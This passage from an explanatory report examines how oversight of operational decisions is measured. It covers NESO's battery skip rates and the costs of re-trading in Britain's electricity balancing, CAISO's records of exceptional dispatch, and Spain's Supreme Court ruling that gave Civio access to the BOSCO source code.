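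NESO (2026) reported that the rate then rose from 30% in May to 39% in July, above the 36% that NESO (2025) reported for August 2025. But NESO had scheduled a change of method for 25 June, when the calculation would start using new data on how much energy each storage unit can deliver or absorb. It also planned further changes to the exclusions over the summer. The July figure could therefore reflect worse decisions, a different calculation or both. NESO could separate the two effects by also publishing July's rate under the old method.

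Battery companies see the trend differently. Modo Energy published *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) on 10 September, and its companion analysis found that NESO had dispatched 5% of the battery offers that were cheap enough to use, down from 12% a year earlier. These figures cover only offers, and they must have been calculated differently from the 38% figure, which implies that engineers used 62% of such energy. They are still a reason not to treat the half-year improvement as settled.

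### Causes, complaints and costs

The dispute began before NESO published any skip rates. In September 2024 a group of developers, including Zenobē and Harmony Energy, wrote to the government and the system operator, arguing that the control room consistently bypassed batteries even when they were the cheapest and fastest option. They said this held back investment and raised consumers' bills (Green, 2024, *UK’s Electricity System Operator ‘underusing’ battery storage to solve network constraints*). Many companies later asked for batteries to have the same skip rate as fossil-fuel plants. NESO chose not to set targets by technology, but it publishes the rates and promises to investigate outliers.

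NESO accepts that skip rates have been too high, but says some skips are unavoidable because engineers must keep the system secure, respect the network's limits and allow for how quickly each plant can respond. It attributes the improvement during 2025 to the Open Balancing Platform and to a tool that shows engineers the near-real-time skip rate and which units to instruct next. That explanation is plausible, but the tool and the platform came at the same time as extra staff, training and a growing battery fleet, so it's impossible to tell from the trend alone how much each contributed.

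Some causes remain contested. At a forum in January 2026, a participant objected that engineers hold batteries back in case they need them later, even though NESO could buy reserve contracts for that purpose. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* replies that the method does not exempt such skips. The new data on stored energy may help, because an engineer who knows how long a battery can run has less reason to avoid using it. Storage units must supply these data by 5 November 2026.

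The same document puts the cost of skips at about £2.9 million a month. Total balancing costs were £236 million in August 2025, so skips made up roughly 1% of the bill while the skip rate was 36%. The rate measures energy, so a skipped megawatt-hour counts the same whether the price difference was a penny or £100. The cost estimate leaves out actions taken outside the Balancing Mechanism and the income that battery owners lost. It falls by about a quarter if each battery can charge and discharge only once a day. Even so, consumers would learn more from the monthly cost than from the rate.

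### When choosing the cheapest unit costs more

The current argument is about storage in places that produce more power than the network can carry away, such as Scotland on a windy day. NESO must pay a unit there to produce less and a unit elsewhere, usually a gas plant in England or Wales, to produce more. A battery is often the cheapest unit to turn down because it keeps its energy and can sell it later.

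That is also the problem. If the battery resells the same energy for a later half-hour and the network is still full, NESO has to turn it down again and buy more gas-fired power. Ofgem calls this repetitive re-trading. A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose the network is full for three half-hours and a battery plans to discharge 25 MWh in the first. It charges NESO nothing to stop, a wind farm charges £60 per MWh, and replacement gas costs £100 per MWh:

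| | Turn down the battery | Turn down the wind farm |
|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | £2,500 for gas | £1,500 for wind and £2,500 for gas |
| Second half-hour | £2,500, as the battery resells | £0, as the battery is empty |
| Third half-hour | £2,500, as the battery resells | £0 |
| Total | £7,500 | £4,000 |

Turning down the wind farm appears to cost £1,500 too much in the first half-hour but saves £3,500 over the whole episode. A measure based on price would count it as a skip. NESO confirms that engineers sometimes pass over storage for this reason and that it records these decisions as skips. A falling skip rate could therefore mean higher costs in these places.

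How often this happens is uncertain. NESO estimates that re-trading added £64 million to balancing costs in the 2024–25 financial year and £99 million in 2025–26. The estimate counts a half-hour if a storage unit raised its planned output within 12 hours of an earlier instruction to reduce it. Ofgem notes that a unit may have raised its output for another reason and that the method ignores any fall in wholesale prices from the extra sales, but it considers the figures useful as an order of magnitude. Pumped storage accounted for about 80% of the cost over the two years, but the monthly cost from batteries rose from £0.09 million in April 2024 to £3.9 million in March 2026.

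Neither NESO nor Ofgem accuses the owners of misconduct simply for reselling. The national price gives Scottish batteries an incentive to sell even when Scotland has too much power, and some batteries must discharge to fulfil other contracts with NESO. Algorithms make many of these decisions, with varying involvement from traders. Ofgem expects owners to ensure their algorithms don't move sales into periods when NESO is likely to pay them to stop, and to document the assumptions behind their prices.

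In August 2026, NESO's *Storage Behind Constraints* (2026) proposed that engineers first turn down generators or increase demand, then stop storage units from discharging, and only then instruct them to charge, in price order within each group. NESO also considered software that would weigh the later cost of re-trading before each instruction, but judged that nobody can yet forecast that cost quickly and reliably enough. A consultation on the options runs from 29 October to 26 November 2026.

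Storage companies object. In Regen's *ESN response to NESO feedback request on repetitive retrading options* (2026), the Electricity Storage Network, an industry group, warns that developing this and other market reforms in isolation could undermine investors' confidence. Modo Energy calculates that banning such storage from the Balancing Mechanism would remove most of its benefit there, leaving only about £11 million. NESO's proposal is milder than a ban because engineers could still call on storage after the generators. It might still waste cheap renewable power that a battery could have absorbed, so NESO also shortlisted a version that lets storage charge in price order.

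Under the rule, an engineer who skips a battery to prevent re-trading would be following instructions, much like a loan officer applying a bank's policy override, rather than using their own judgment as they do now. NESO would need to report these skips separately. If it left its measure alone, engineers who followed the rule would appear to make mistakes, and if it excluded these skips, the skip rate would fall without any improvement in decisions.

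NESO has designed another measure for areas where the network is full. It groups the units behind each bottleneck and compares the ones engineers used with the cheapest in the group. This fills the gap left by treating all system actions as correct, but NESO assumes that every unit relieves the bottleneck equally well. The measure is also still calculated separately for each five-minute window, so it would count the choice of the wind farm as a skip. NESO had planned to publish the data by mid-2026, and on 17 September it held a webinar on their format and results, as announced in its *Skips Behind Constraints Data Publication Update* (2026).

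### California's record of manual instructions

California's grid operator, CAISO, publishes records of manual instructions that resemble overrides. Its market software normally sets each power station's output. Operators can issue a manual instruction, called an exceptional dispatch, when they need a plant that the software did not select or a different output from one it did. CAISO reports these instructions to the federal energy regulator with their reasons, such as a local network problem or a software limitation.

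The reports start from what a person did, while NESO uses a price ranking to infer what a person should have done. CAISO's market monitor also separates energy that was cheap enough for the market to have chosen anyway from energy that cost more than the market price. Only the more expensive energy resembles a skip, since an operator can intervene by hand and still make the choice the software would have made.

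Exceptional dispatch has usually supplied less than 1% of the electricity California uses. This figure can't be compared directly with Britain's skip rate, which is a share of the electricity adjusted to keep the system in balance rather than of all electricity used. If a country uses 10,000 MWh, its operator adjusts 500 MWh for balancing, and 150 MWh of that counts as skipped, the skip rate is 30% by the British calculation and 1.5% as a share of all electricity used.

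California's count also leaves out some human influence. Operators can adjust the demand forecast before the software runs, which changes what it selects without an exceptional dispatch. Polish job-centre counsellors did much the same when they chose an answer that led to the profile they wanted. CAISO's monitor also reports on these forecast adjustments, and an auditor needs both sets of figures.

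### BOSCO and the rules for an electricity discount

In Spain, the dispute was over access to the rules. The *bono social* is a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. When someone applies, the electricity supplier sends their details to BOSCO, a government program that checks them against official records and reports whether the applicant qualifies. BOSCO applies fixed rules that programmers wrote from a 2017 royal decree, without machine learning. BOSCO has no override rate to measure because the supplier's staff have no discretion to change the result.

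Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, built an online tool to help people check whether they qualified for the discount. It came to suspect that BOSCO was refusing people whom the decree entitled to it. The alleged errors affected some people on widows' pensions and some large families, who could qualify regardless of income. In 2018 Civio asked the government for the program's technical specification, test results and source code.

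Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release the documents but not the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property law. A central administrative court rejected Civio's claim for the code in 2021, and the National Court rejected its appeal in 2024, accepting concerns about security as well as intellectual property.

The Supreme Court reversed this in judgment 1119/2025, dated 11 September 2025, and recognised Civio's right to the source code. It held that intellectual property is not an absolute exception to the right of access to public information. The state had written BOSCO to administer a social benefit and had no commercial product to protect. The court also did not accept that security risks justified keeping the whole program secret, and stressed that citizens need to be able to scrutinise software that public bodies use to make decisions about their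 rights.

The judgment let outsiders compare BOSCO's rules with the decree, though it did not find that the program had wrongly refused any particular person. As in the earlier parental leave example, a backward query from the refusal of a widow's application could return only correct links even if the program handled her type of pension wrongly.

Outsiders can find some errors without the code, as Civio's allegations show. A tester could submit invented applicants, such as a widow on the minimum pension or a family with four children and no income record, and check each answer against the law. This works well for cases the tester thinks of, but a programmer and a lawyer with the code could look for errors in other cases, including rare combinations of circumstances that nobody would try.

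The code alone would not reveal an outdated income figure in another agency's records. If the government has changed the program since the disputed refusals, investigators would need the version in use at the time. If they found a faulty rule there, the government could use a forward query to find the households affected.
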